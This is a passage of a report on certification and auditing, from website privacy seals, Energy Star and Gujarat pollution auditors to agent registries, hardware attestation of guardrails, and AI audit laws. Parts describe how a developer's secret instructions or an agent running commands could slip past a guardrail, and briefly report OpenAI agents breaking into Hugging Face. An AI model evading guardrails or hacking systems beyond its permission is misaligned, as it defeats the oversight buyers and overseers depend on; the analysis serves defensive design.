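Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal deserved more trust than others. He used ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor's software visits sites automatically, gives each sign-up form its own email address and counts the messages that arrive. It also installs the programs a site offers on a separate virtual computer and scans for spyware. Edelman treated sites that failed such tests as untrustworthy. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

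He ran the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a rival seal with stricter entry rules.

| Seal | Untrustworthy sites among those with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have a TRUSTe seal. The ratio in the invented market for the free agent badge was 2, so that example was plausible. The TRUSTe result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

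Edelman blames lax checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves, and it earned a fee of up to $7,999 a year from a site it certified and nothing from one it turned away. The seal's early members were reputable companies, and worse ones joined later. Going by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, none of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 5.4% in the table covers only members among the most visited sites.)

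The evidence that stricter entry rules work is weaker. Only three BBBOnLine sites failed, and the seal's advantage was not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

Responding to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal. The first objection has some merit, because SiteAdvisor marks down sites that send floods of email, which TRUSTe's rules allowed. A site could therefore keep every promise in its privacy policy and still count as untrustworthy. Edelman answers that users take the seal as a sign of general good business practice. Both could be right, since a seal can be accurate within its scope and still mislead the people who see it. The 12%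 figure doesn't measure how trustworthy the other 88% were.

The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed privacy seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. In 2014 it brought a case against TRUSTe, a privacy seal provider. According to the FTC (2015), TRUSTe had promised to recertify its members every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe let members keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to pay $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed review. According to the law firm Hunton, it also had to send the FTC a sworn statement about its certification programmes every year for ten years.

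The FTC acted because TRUSTe had broken its promises, not because it had certified bad websites. A certifier that never promised yearly checks would have been harder to pursue. A record like Pellow's shows the date of the last test, so buyers could spot a missed check themselves.

### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. Until 2011, most manufacturers could get it using only their own figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested how easy it was to cheat. It set up four fake companies, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for the label for 20 invented products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) gives the outcome for each product. The table groups the outcomes by whether the programme required an outside check.

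| | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside check required (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside check required (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system had accepted its energy figures because they were plausible, and officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description. Several of the agent directories described earlier check only an entry's format, so they could accept something equally absurd. The label also had commercial value, as real firms asked to buy products from two of the fake companies.

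The outside checks worked only when an official confirmed them. GAO claimed that a trade body had tested its ventilating fan. Officials asked the trade body, learned that it hadn't, and rejected the fan. For an air cleaner, GAO left the laboratory's file number blank and later said by email that the product met the standard. Officials accepted that and approved the product, although the photograph on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. An agent registry should therefore get test results from the laboratory, not from the developer.

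GAO measured how easily a dishonest company could get the label. It did not measure how many labelled products fell short or test the programme's checks on products already in shops.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was already planning a reform, and new rules took effect on 1 January 2011, according to a follow-up report, GAO's *Energy Star*. A manufacturer can now use the label only after an outside certifier approves the product, based on tests in a laboratory the EPA recognises. Manufacturers can still use their own laboratories if the tests are witnessed or supervised, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*. Each year, certifiers also select and obtain a sample of labelled products and have them retested in a third-party laboratory, though the manufacturer still pays for the retests.

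ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Rates* (2024) reports that certifiers retested 1,218 models in 2023 and 94% complied. The EPA disqualified 74 products. These are the programme's own figures. The EPA can nominate up to half of the products for testing, and the certifiers choose the rest at random. If the EPA nominates products it suspects of failing, the compliance rate for all labelled products is higher than 94%. A separate figure for the randomly chosen products would be more useful to buyers.

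There is no comparable rate from before 2011, so the 94% can't show how much the reform helped. The yearly results have at least shown that light bulbs failed more often than other products, and in 2013 the EPA began to require extra tests of compact fluorescent bulbs from manufacturers with poor records. ENERGY STAR says the disqualification rate for those bulbs then fell "meaningfully".

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

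The best evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution. Among other safeguards, a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke dishonest auditors' licences.

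Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories in a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit. Other factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was often less than the measurements would have cost.
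- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at factories in the old system. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's estimates.

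| | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. For one air pollutant, auditors in the old system reported 73% of factories in the band just under the limit, but only 19% were there when the readings were repeated.

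Some firms audited factories in both groups and reported more pollution at those in the new system, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms signing up.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit.

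Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes produced the effect, because every factory in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some would probably fail alone. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with some repeat readings. If auditors were assigned at random but badly paid, they might still skip the measurements. The accuracy bonus may have had its own effect, since auditors in the new system reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else could have changed at the same time.

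The same package might not work as well elsewhere. Gujarat's regulator often punished polluters and could have a factory's electricity cut off, so factories had good reason to care about an honest report.

### Paying and assigning the testers of agents

An agent registry could copy most of this system. When Pellow submits its invoice agent, it would pay a fixed fee into a common fund. The registry would randomly pick a laboratory from those qualified to test agents that handle payments, and the fund would pay the laboratory the same amount whether the agent passed or failed. Unlike AIUC, the registry shouldn't run the tests itself, because it would then have to check its own work.

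A second laboratory would repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same submitted files, without knowing the first results. If a test costs $5,000, an invented figure, the retests add about $1,000 to the average fee. Retesting a fifth is enough to make repeated cheating risky. If a retest always exposes a false pass, a laboratory that issues ten false passes has about an 11% chance of escaping detection ($0.8^{10}$).

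Agent tests are harder to compare than pollution readings, because an agent may respond differently each time. Suppose the first laboratory finds 9 wrong drafts in 300 runs and the second finds 15. If the runs are independent and both laboratories work equally well, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. But if the first laboratory found an average of 6 fewer wrong drafts per agent over 20 retested agents, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The registry should therefore judge laboratories on their whole record, not on one disagreement. It should also arrange retests quickly, before the company that hosts the model changes it.

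Random assignment has a drawback, because a laboratory that already knows an agent can test a new version faster and may know where it is weak. The registry could let a laboratory keep an agent for a year before assigning it at random again.

Finally, the registry should publish the total failures and withdrawals it has recorded for each laboratory. It should report the results of random retests separately from retests of agents it had reason to suspect. TRUSTe's 12% rejection rate would have been much more informative alongside the failure rate of the sites it accepted.

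### The 2026 debate among AI evaluators

Organisations that test the most advanced AI models face similar problems. NPR reports that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

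The companies can also limit what an evaluator examines. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the evaluation nonprofit METR published an independent investigation. Its investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but the scope agreed with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to also see training data and intermediate versions of a model, arguing that some warning signs may appear during training and disappear before release.

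Evaluators that refuse money from AI companies can still have conflicts of interest. METR takes no payment from them, but it has disclosed that its free use of their products and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with the companies' employees. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. NPR points out that Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

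Complete separation between auditors and developers may not be possible. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, so a random draw would often pick one with a connection to the developer. This should be less of a problem for agents like Pellow's, because testing whether an invoice can deceive an agent takes less specialised knowledge than testing a new model for biological risks.

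Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI refuses money from the leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of their models. To pay for audits on a larger scale, Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". MINT Lab reports that he is most confident about the need for an explicit policy. Without one, he fears that evaluators will drift towards taking money from the companies they audit and towards weak standards, as he thinks happened in financial auditing.

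### Who could make developers accept an assigned tester?

Paying testers from a common fund and assigning them at random works only if somebody can impose it. A developer that doubts its own agent would rather choose the tester, and if one registry won't allow that, another may. Kokotajlo thinks the law must require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

A legal duty to have an audit isn't enough. Gujarat's factories already had one when their auditors were misreporting. Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, but the developers will commission the auditors themselves, as the factories did. In the trial, the regulator wrote to the factories about the new rules, and a factory that submitted no audit risked closure. About 30% of the factories in the new system still submitted none each year. No registry of agents has comparable power over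 developers.

The owner of a valuable label can set some requirements for its use without a law that covers every product. Energy Star is voluntary, but the EPA owns the trademark and could require outside certification from anyone using it. Many manufacturers had good reason to agree because federal agencies generally have to buy labelled or similarly efficient products, and some buyers get rebates or tax credits. BBBOnLine also controlled its seal, but few websites wanted it enough to go through the stricter process. An agent registry could probably insist on assigned testers only if platforms or large buyers required its badge.

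Until then, the registry could start with random retests and published failure rates. Developers would still choose their laboratories, but the registry would accept results only from laboratories that agreed to retests. Buyers could then see which laboratories had passed agents that later failed, so developers who wanted buyers to believe their badges would have less reason to choose a lenient laboratory.

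## Cryptographic proof that a safeguard ran

Assigned testers and random retests make test results more trustworthy, but they can't show a buyer that the developer still runs the version the laboratory tested. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check part of this with hardware. The system lets a user confirm that an agent's response passed through a named open-source guardrail, a safety filter that checks what an agent reads, writes or does. The developer can keep the rest of the agent secret, including its instructions. Most of the researchers work at Sahara AI, which develops software for agents, and they have built a working prototype.

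### Hashes, signatures and isolated hardware

A hash is a short string that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If Pellow signs the hash of its agent's code, buyers know which code Pellow vouches for, but not whether its servers run that code.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can supply evidence that a safeguard ran. It is an isolated part of a computer that even the operating system cannot read or change. When a program starts there, the TEE computes the program's hash and can sign it with a key that the developer doesn't have. In remote attestation, someone elsewhere obtains and checks the signed hash. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends on the type of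 TEE, an up-to-date list of approved hashes, and trust in the hardware vendor.

### The protocol step by step

Suppose Pellow wants to prove that its agent follows a public rule that blocks any draft payment to an account not on the customer's supplier list.

1. Pellow puts the rule in a public "wrapper" program that handles all the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs.
2. The TEE loads the wrapper and records its hash, $m$.
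3. Pellow loads its private agent into the wrapper. The hash $m$ does not cover this part.
4. For an input $x$, the agent produces a response $r$, which the rule checks. The wrapper computes $d=\mathrm{Hash}(x,r)$ and obtains a signed statement containing $m$ and $d$.
5. The user checks that the signature is genuine, that $m$ is the hash of the public wrapper, and that $d$ matches the input and response the user saw.

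If Pellow removed the rule, $m$ would change, and if it altered the response afterwards, $d$ would no longer match. The user learns nothing about the agent's instructions, but the protocol doesn't hide the user's messages from Pellow.

The check of $m$ is only as reliable as the hash the user compares it with. According to the project's web page, Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a user can get the expected hash from the developer's published program or compute it from the source code. A user who relies on Pellow's published program learns only that Pellow runs what it released. Somebody still has to read the source code and confirm that it contains the rule. A registry could do this once for each version and publish the hash. The hashes in the paper's example and on the web page already differ, presumably because the code had changed, so the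 registry would have to keep up with new versions.

### The trial on OpenClaw

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw agents on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) server. The agents could reach their language model, GPT-5.1, only through a program inside the TEE, which applied the guardrail. The researchers tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which searches the web to check factual claims.

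Verification failed in all 10 trials with altered guardrail code, all 100 with an altered signed statement and all 100 with an altered response. This confirms that the hashes and signatures work as intended, but none of these trials tested whether harmful content could get past a guardrail.

The table gives the average time for each step.

| Step | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
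| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Response in the Llama Guard trial | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Response in the Loki trial | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the signed statement takes another 0.1 seconds, and checking it takes about 0.005 seconds. A fact-checked answer takes about 23 seconds instead of 18, and most of the added time comes from the fact check. The paper's headline figure of 34% is the average of the first two rows, but the average of all four is about 30%.

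The server costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that can run OpenClaw, because the whole guardrail program has to fit in the TEE's memory. Running it continuously would cost about $140 a month, excluding language model fees. Pellow could easily afford that, though a hobbyist might not.

The cost is this low partly because both GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard run on other companies' servers. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small language model inside an AWS TEE without a graphics processor. It produced fewer than two tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor outside a TEE. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on the graphics processor. (The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the graphics processor with an ordinary processor outside a TEE.) Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics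 processors with TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

### Does the guardrail catch the harm?

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the cryptographic proof as proof that an agent is safe. In their trial, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. If 5% of an agent's messages were unsafe, about 2.6% of the messages that passed Llama Guard would still be unsafe at these error rates. Loki caught 81% of false answers but also flagged 39% of true ones.

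Neither guardrail would help Pellow's customers much, because a draft payment to a fraudster needn't contain offensive language or a false claim about the world. *NOMOS* (2026) distinguishes filters that govern text from gates that govern tool calls. A gate with a fixed rule suits this kind of proof better, because a reader can work out from its code which payments it will block. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that, in tests of one such gate, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without it and none with it. But Pellow's gate would still allow a payment to a real supplier for goods that never arrived.

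A dishonest developer can also study a public guardrail and write secret instructions that lead the agent to produce harmful output the guardrail misses. The proof would still be valid, because the guardrail did run. Jin and colleagues therefore advise users to accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers best practice. Buyers would still have to trust the guardrail's reviewers, but one good review could serve every agent that uses the same guardrail.

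Another weakness is that the agent runs in the same TEE as the guardrail. If the agent can execute arbitrary commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the recorded hash. Jin says in *ClawGuard* that the assurance holds only if no such commands run, and suggests letting developers load only text instructions, not code. That would suit Pellow, but it would exclude many coding agents, which may need a guardrail more than most agents do.

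### Trust in the hardware, and actions outside it

In the prototype, AWS hosts the server, computes the hash and signs the statement. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* explains that the evidence ultimately depends on AWS's hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers. Trusting Pellow's proof on this basis is reasonable because AWS has little to gain from lying about an invoice agent.

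A developer that hosts its own server is a harder case, because it has both physical access to the hardware and a reason to cheat. In 2025, researchers showed that someone who attaches a device to a server's memory can extract secrets from current TEEs. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the company's protection is not meant to cover such physical attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) likewise says users of AMD's TEE must trust whoever hosts the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes guarded data centres as more resistant, since the attacker needs access to the machine. A registry should therefore record who hosts the hardware and give less weight to statements from a developer's own server.

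Even with sound hardware, the proof covers only the measured code. It can show that the wrapper sent a message to the company hosting Llama Guard, but not that the company ran the real Llama Guard. It also covers one response at a time. Pellow could run a second copy of its agent without the rule, and a customer who never checked for proof wouldn't notice. In the researchers' Telegram demonstration, the signed hash covers the response but not the question, so a user can't confirm which question the agent answered. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a broader statement that would show whether an agent's observed actions stayed within the limits of its authorised job.

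### Signed badges and signed logs

Signed badges and logs don't need a trusted execution environment (TEE), but they prove less. A signed badge still depends on its issuer being truthful. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call A2A's agent cards "fundamentally self-claims" in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

A signed log can record each action an agent takes, who authorised it and what happened. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a log to an aircraft crew's logbook, and hardware attestation to a sealed flight recorder. If Pellow secretly replaced the agent's model, the log's signature could still be valid, because it identifies the key and not the software that used it.

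| Evidence | What a successful check shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed badge | The issuer awarded it and nobody has altered it | The claim behind the badge, or the version now running |
| Signed log | The key's holder made the record and nobody has altered it since | Missing or invented entries |
| Attestation of a guardrail | The measured code ran in a TEE | The guardrail's accuracy, or anything outside the measured code |

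Sokolov recommends using a log and attestation together. In a small trial, he put the hash of a logged outcome into a signed hardware statement, along with a new random number chosen by the checker. The check detected a swapped model, a reused statement and a forged outcome. The trial used emulated hardware and a stand-in for the model, so it shows the design is feasible but not how secure it would be in practice. Pellow's customers would benefit from both, because the attestation could show that the payment rule was running and the log could show who approved a particular payment.

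### Which fields of a record could it support?

The table applies this to Pellow's record. It assumes that the public wrapper handles every tool call and that the access keys for the mailbox and bank exist only inside the TEE.

| Field | Could attestation replace the developer's word today? |
|---|---|
| Version | Yes, if the wrapper also hashes the private agent and includes that hash in the signed statement |
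| Tools, data read and actions allowed | Yes, for limits that the public wrapper enforces |
| Spending limit | Yes, though a limit at the bank is simpler |
| Model | Partly: it shows which service the wrapper called, but not which model answered |
| Data sharing | Partly: it shows where the wrapper sends invoice text, but not whether the recipient deletes it |
| Sandbox test | Not for an agent that relies on an outside model such as Model M |
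| Owner, human approval and error reports | No |

Cryptographic proof is most useful for claims that customers can't check from the permissions they grant. For example, a public wrapper could limit the agent to the "Invoices" folder, which Gmail's read permission can't do. This depends on the assumption about keys, because without it Pellow could read the other folders with separate software.

Other companies could also require the proof before granting access. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes how an outside service can compare a program's hash with an approved list before granting a request. Pellow's customers could ask their bank to accept draft payments only from the approved wrapper. The bank's software could check the proof for every payment in a few thousandths of a second, but few people would check the proof behind a chat message.

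Test results are harder to support. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, an auditor loads its tests into a TEE and a developer loads its model, without either seeing the other's files. The TEE runs the tests and signs the result along with hashes of the tests and the model. Users can later confirm that they are using the same model, which would rule out a test result that describes an older version. But the prototype used a compressed version of a small model, which had 51% accuracy on a knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed version. Model M's maker would also have to agree to run the model this way.

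Allen and colleagues describe a related way to examine an agent's private code, in which a language model inside a TEE reads the code and publishes a score with the code's hash. They leave open whether a developer could write code that deceives the model. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs, could remove the need to trust a hardware maker, but Allen and colleagues consider the tools for applying them to large language models early-stage. A proof about an agent's code also would not show that the live agent runs that code.

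Jin describes the OpenClaw system as a research prototype. It is impractical for agents that must run arbitrary commands and, because it needs a cloud server with a TEE, for agents on a user's own computer. In its current form, it would also work poorly for voice agents because it waits for the complete response before checking it. On platforms where customers add their own tools, the wrapper would have to handle each new tool. The best candidates are hosted agents like Pellow's, with a few fixed tools, no need to run code, and a rule short enough for an outsider to review.

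## Audits and conformity assessment required by law

Cryptographic proof, like most of the checks described so far, is voluntary, so a developer with doubts about its agent can avoid it. A law can remove that option. The EU requires developers of some AI systems to show that they comply with its rules, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI companies. But the EU lets most of these developers assess themselves, the Illinois audits cover companies and their models, and neither law would require anyone to test an agent like Pellow's.

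### The EU's two procedures

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling such a system, its developer must complete a conformity assessment, usually by one of two procedures.

Under internal control (Annex VI of the Act), the developer checks its own technical documentation, development process and quality management against the requirements and then signs a declaration of conformity, with no one outside the company involved.

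Under Annex VII, the developer submits its documentation and quality management system to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. The notified body can examine the training and test data, demand more tests or run its own. If the AI system complies, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years and returns for periodic audits.

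Annex III lists eight areas in which AI systems can be high-risk. Only one of them, biometrics, can require a notified body.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Systems for employment, education, essential services such as credit, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or the courts | The developer |
| Remote biometric identification, some biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, if the developer has fully applied official EU standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
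| The same biometric systems without those standards | A notified body |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the official standards were late.

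Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, not its permissions. Pellow's invoice agent can draft a company's payments to suppliers, but that use is not on the list. If Pellow also sold an agent that ranked job applicants, it would be high-risk even if it could only read files, and Pellow would assess it under internal control. If a customer instead set up a general-purpose agent to rank applicants, the customer could take on the developer's duties, including the assessment.

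The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Replacing the model in a hiring agent could qualify. Routine edits to its instructions might not require a new assessment if Pellow had planned for them, so an agent could change a good deal under the same declaration.

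### What the CE mark and the database show

The developer of a high-risk system puts a CE mark on it to declare that the system meets the requirements. If a notified body took part in the assessment, the body's identification number follows the mark. A CE mark on Pellow's hiring agent with no number after it would therefore mean that Pellow had assessed the agent alone. The mark otherwise looks the same, and few buyers are likely to know what a missing number means.

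Developers must also enter most Annex III systems in an EU database. The public can read most of it, but entries on policing and migration go into a restricted section. Each entry gives the developer's name and describes the system's purpose, the information it uses and how it works. It also includes the declaration of conformity, any certificate from a notified body and, usually, the instructions for use.

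The database has no field for permissions or for the results of attacks. An employer using the hiring agent would also want to know whether a sentence hidden in a CV can raise an applicant's ranking. The instructions must state how accurate and secure the system was in testing, so a persistent reader may find some evidence there, although under internal control the developer supplies the figures.

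### Are there enough assessors?

BSI, which also offers AIUC-1 audits, launched an assessment for high-risk biometric systems on 14 October 2026. The assessment follows the Annex VII procedure, but it is a pilot because BSI is not yet a notified body under the AI Act. Until it becomes one, BSI can help a developer prepare but cannot issue the certificate the law requires.

Biometric Update reports that a competitor, DEKRA, is slightly further along. In March, the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited it to assess the same kinds of system, but DEKRA has not announced its designation as a notified body either. It needs that designation to issue the certificate legally.

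Several other firms sell technical tests and voluntary certificates that do not replace the required assessment, but a developer could display a certificate in a way that suggests official approval. The assessors still have about a year to prepare, and only biometric systems will depend on them. If the EU required outside tests of every agent that can handle payments, it would need many more assessors, with skills that a biometrics specialist may not have.

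### American laws on AI auditing

Two states and the White House took different approaches to auditing in 2026. The table shows how much each would tell the public.

| Measure | Who is subject to it | Who checks | Against what | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The largest AI developers | An auditor the developer hires | The Act's rules, including the developer's own safety framework | A summary and a redacted report |
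| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Auditors that want a state designation | A state agency | Criteria the agency has yet to write | The criteria, but no audit results |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Auditors that assess AI for compliance with state law | A state agency | Rules on independence and reporting | Details about the auditor, but not its findings |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The six companies that signed | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Nothing specified |

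### Illinois audits a developer's promises

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of leading AI developers. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

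The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these companies to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The company chooses the thresholds and many of the safeguards. The auditor checks whether the company complied but does not have to test a model, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

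The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the rules on independence are stricter than those for most of the certificates described earlier. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest among its staff. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

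The developer must publish the report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but generally has to explain each kind of redaction. The public will learn much less about critical safety incidents. Developers must report these to the state within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2029 the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them.

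Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm considers the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their most advanced models in those states as well as elsewhere.

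Little of this covers a deployed agent. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It covers theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but only on that scale. At Pellow's limit of £2,000 per payment, a fraud would need several hundred thousand payments to qualify. Pellow's customers could usefully learn from the audit whether the maker of Model M kept its own safety promises, but they would learn little about the risk from a false invoice.

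### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California bills on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become a designated "independent verification organization". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire one. A designated auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates and regardless of the result. It must report each year on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence, but does not have to report which systems failed.

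The California State Assembly analysed an earlier draft with two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and another for systems that substantially exceed its requirements. This would have resembled an official two-tier scheme, but the final law contains neither.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of an AI company's controls for compliance with California law must be registered. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess safeguards they designed themselves or assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the audited company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules instead. AIUC-1 is voluntary, so it probably isn't an audit for compliance with state law, and the ban on auditors assessing their own safeguards wouldn't apply. If it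 did, it would prevent the arrangement at AIUC that worries its critics, in which the same company advises a vendor and then tests it.

The auditor must state in its report what it could not assess and any important gaps in the evidence. Buyers would find this very useful, but the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

California's auditor registry will resemble the free tier of an agent registry. Auditors will describe themselves and their methods, and the state will publish these descriptions with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Anyone will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. Developers will probably be tempted to advertise a "state-registered auditor" as if California had approved its work.

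### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document. Each company commits to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

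One of the controls applies directly to agents. The companies promise to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single test method. The audit reports go to each company's board, and the companies have not committed to publishing them. The companies plan to meet to develop shared standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its steps might later become law.

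### Liability for a false safety claim

A false claim about an AI agent can be illegal under laws that do not mention agents. In the United States, the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. The FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them.

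If Pellow's record says "cannot send email" and a customer finds that the agent can, the label "unverified" would probably not protect Pellow, because it means that nobody else checked the claim, not that the claim may be false. US courts often treat vague boasts as harmless exaggeration, so a claim like "secure by design" is harder to challenge.

The penalty for a first offence may be small. In 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found it 53% accurate. Workado had to notify customers and stop making claims it couldn't support, but it paid no fine. The FTC usually needs an earlier order or a specific rule before it can seek civil penalties. State attorneys general can also bring cases, many state laws let customers sue, and a competitor can sue over false advertising.

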